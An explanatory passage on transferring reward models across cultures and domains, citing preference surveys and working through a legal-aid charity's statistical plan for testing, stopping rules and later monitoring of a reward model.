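Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers to everyday prompts that reflected different values, such as religious comfort or secular advice for someone facing a loss. Preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, their answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

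Developers usually collect preference labels by asking people to choose between answers that language models have written. On average, a set of four answers sampled in the usual way included one reflecting traditional values only 15% of the time. People can't choose an answer they aren't offered, so hiring more labelers won't help. Ready and Navrud's condition that attributes must vary at the study site applies here too. Zhang and colleagues found that asking one model to write four answers that represent diverse values raised the figure to 60%.

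Recruiting labelers from the affected group can work well for some questions. In *CARE* (2025), native annotators rated answers to questions about Chinese, Arabic and Japanese culture, and their ratings agreed substantially.

However, a reward model can be less accurate in another country even when it has the right ranking. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) tests reward models partly on survey answers, including opinions on the United States restoring diplomatic relations with Cuba. Among people who gave an opinion, about 91% approved in Argentina and 69% in Mexico. A model that always favoured approval would match the majority in both countries, but its accuracy would be 22 points lower in Mexico.

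### A worked case: legal-aid advice

Suppose a charity gives free legal advice to tenants and wants to use a general reward model to choose between two draft answers to each question. The charity has no preference labels for legal advice. Its figures below are invented.

**Population and judgment.** The people affected are the tenants who contact the charity, including those who read English with difficulty. Lawyers can tell whether an answer is legally sound, but only tenants can tell whether they understand what to do next. The charity therefore always ranks a sound answer above an unsound one, and uses tenants' preferences to choose between two sound answers. Deciding this before seeing results prevents the charity from choosing whichever group makes the reward model look better.

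The charity tests the reward model on nine labeled domains that were not in its training data, and finds accuracies between 66% and 81%. If legal aid, the new domain, is exchangeable with these nine, each of the ten is equally likely to have the lowest accuracy, so the chance that accuracy on legal aid falls below 66% is about one in ten.

This reasoning holds only if the reward model stays the same throughout. If the charity instead trains a new model on eight domains each time and tests it on the ninth, each error rate belongs to one combination of eight training domains and a test domain. With legal aid included, there are 90 combinations, and the charity has tested only nine. By the formula of Andrews and colleagues, the guaranteed chance of doing no worse than the worst result so far drops from nine in ten to one in ten. The real chance is probably much higher, because models that share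 most of their training data tend to behave alike.

Legal aid may also not be exchangeable with the nine labeled domains. If domains like it are anywhere from half to twice as likely to be targets as to be labeled, the guarantee for the unchanged reward model falls from 90% to 69%.

The charity writes down how legal advice differs from the nine domains and what it knows about the effect of each difference.

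| Difference | What the charity knows | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Answers depend on local housing law | A wrong deadline is wrong for everybody | Supply the relevant law with each question |
| Many tenants find legal language difficult | Plain wording helps, but nobody knows how much | Keep the current weight until there are labels |
| Lawyers often add warnings | Tenants may find them useful or confusing | Keep the current weight and ask tenants |
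| Legal answers differ in length | The effect varies between tasks | Keep the current weight |

LegalRewardBench provides some support for the entry on length. Its preferred answers were 88% longer than rejected ones in decision tasks but only 3% longer in knowledge tasks, so a single adjustment for length would be wrong for at least one type of task.

The charity decides to reuse the score and supply the relevant law. It would change the weights only if it had good evidence of how large they should be. For example, adding a weight of 0.4 for plain wording brings the score closer to tenants' preferences only if the right weight is above 0.2, halfway between 0 and 0.4.

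**The tolerance for error should depend on the stakes.** The charity answers 10,000 questions a year. In about 500 of them, only one of the two drafts contains a serious error, such as a missed deadline. The charity's lawyers review answers later and can correct at most 25 such mistakes in time, so the reward model may choose the dangerous draft in no more than 5% of these cases. The charity also requires overall accuracy of at least 65%, because below that the system would cost more to run than it saves.

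**The charity buys a small test set.** It takes real questions from tenants and has the language model it plans to use draft answers that are varied enough to give tenants a real choice. If the reward model gets 70% right on 200 labels, the 95% interval is about 64 to 76%, which includes values below 65%, so the charity can't yet approve the transfer. With the same accuracy on 800 labels, the interval narrows to about 67 to 73%, and the reward model passes. The charity should fix both sample sizes beforehand, since testing twice gives a poor model two chances to pass.

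A random sample of 800 would include only about 40 pairs with a serious error, too few to check the 5% limit. Even if the reward model misjudged 7% of such pairs, it would have about a 5% chance of getting all 40 right. The charity therefore collects more of them. To show with 95% confidence that the model misjudges fewer than 5%, the charity needs 59 such pairs if the model makes no mistakes on them, or 93 if it makes at most one.

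The labels will contain mistakes as well. Huang and colleagues found roughly 80% agreement when they checked a sample of their labels, which is consistent with two people each independently mislabeling about one pair in ten. At that error rate, a measured accuracy of 70% corresponds to a true accuracy of 75%. The charity can estimate the size of this effect by having two people label some of the pairs. It can also use the same test set to evaluate a general language model with a suitable prompt, which may well do better than the reward model.

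**Decide what would stop the transfer.** The charity writes these rules down before it sees any labels:

- Stop after 200 labels if accuracy is 58% or lower, because the whole interval is then below 65%.
- Stop after 800 labels if accuracy is 68% or lower, because the interval still includes values below 65%.
- Stop if the reward model prefers the dangerous draft in two or more of the 93 serious pairs.

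Passing these tests would justify using the reward model to choose between two drafts, but not training a language model on its scores. Choosing between two drafts gives a K of only about 0.19, by the usual best-of-N formula K = ln N − (N − 1)/N, while training can give a much larger K. If the charity later trains a language model on the scores, it should have lawyers and tenants judge new answers at regular intervals. If their ratings fall while the reward model's scores keep rising, the charity should stop training and go back to an earlier version of the language model.
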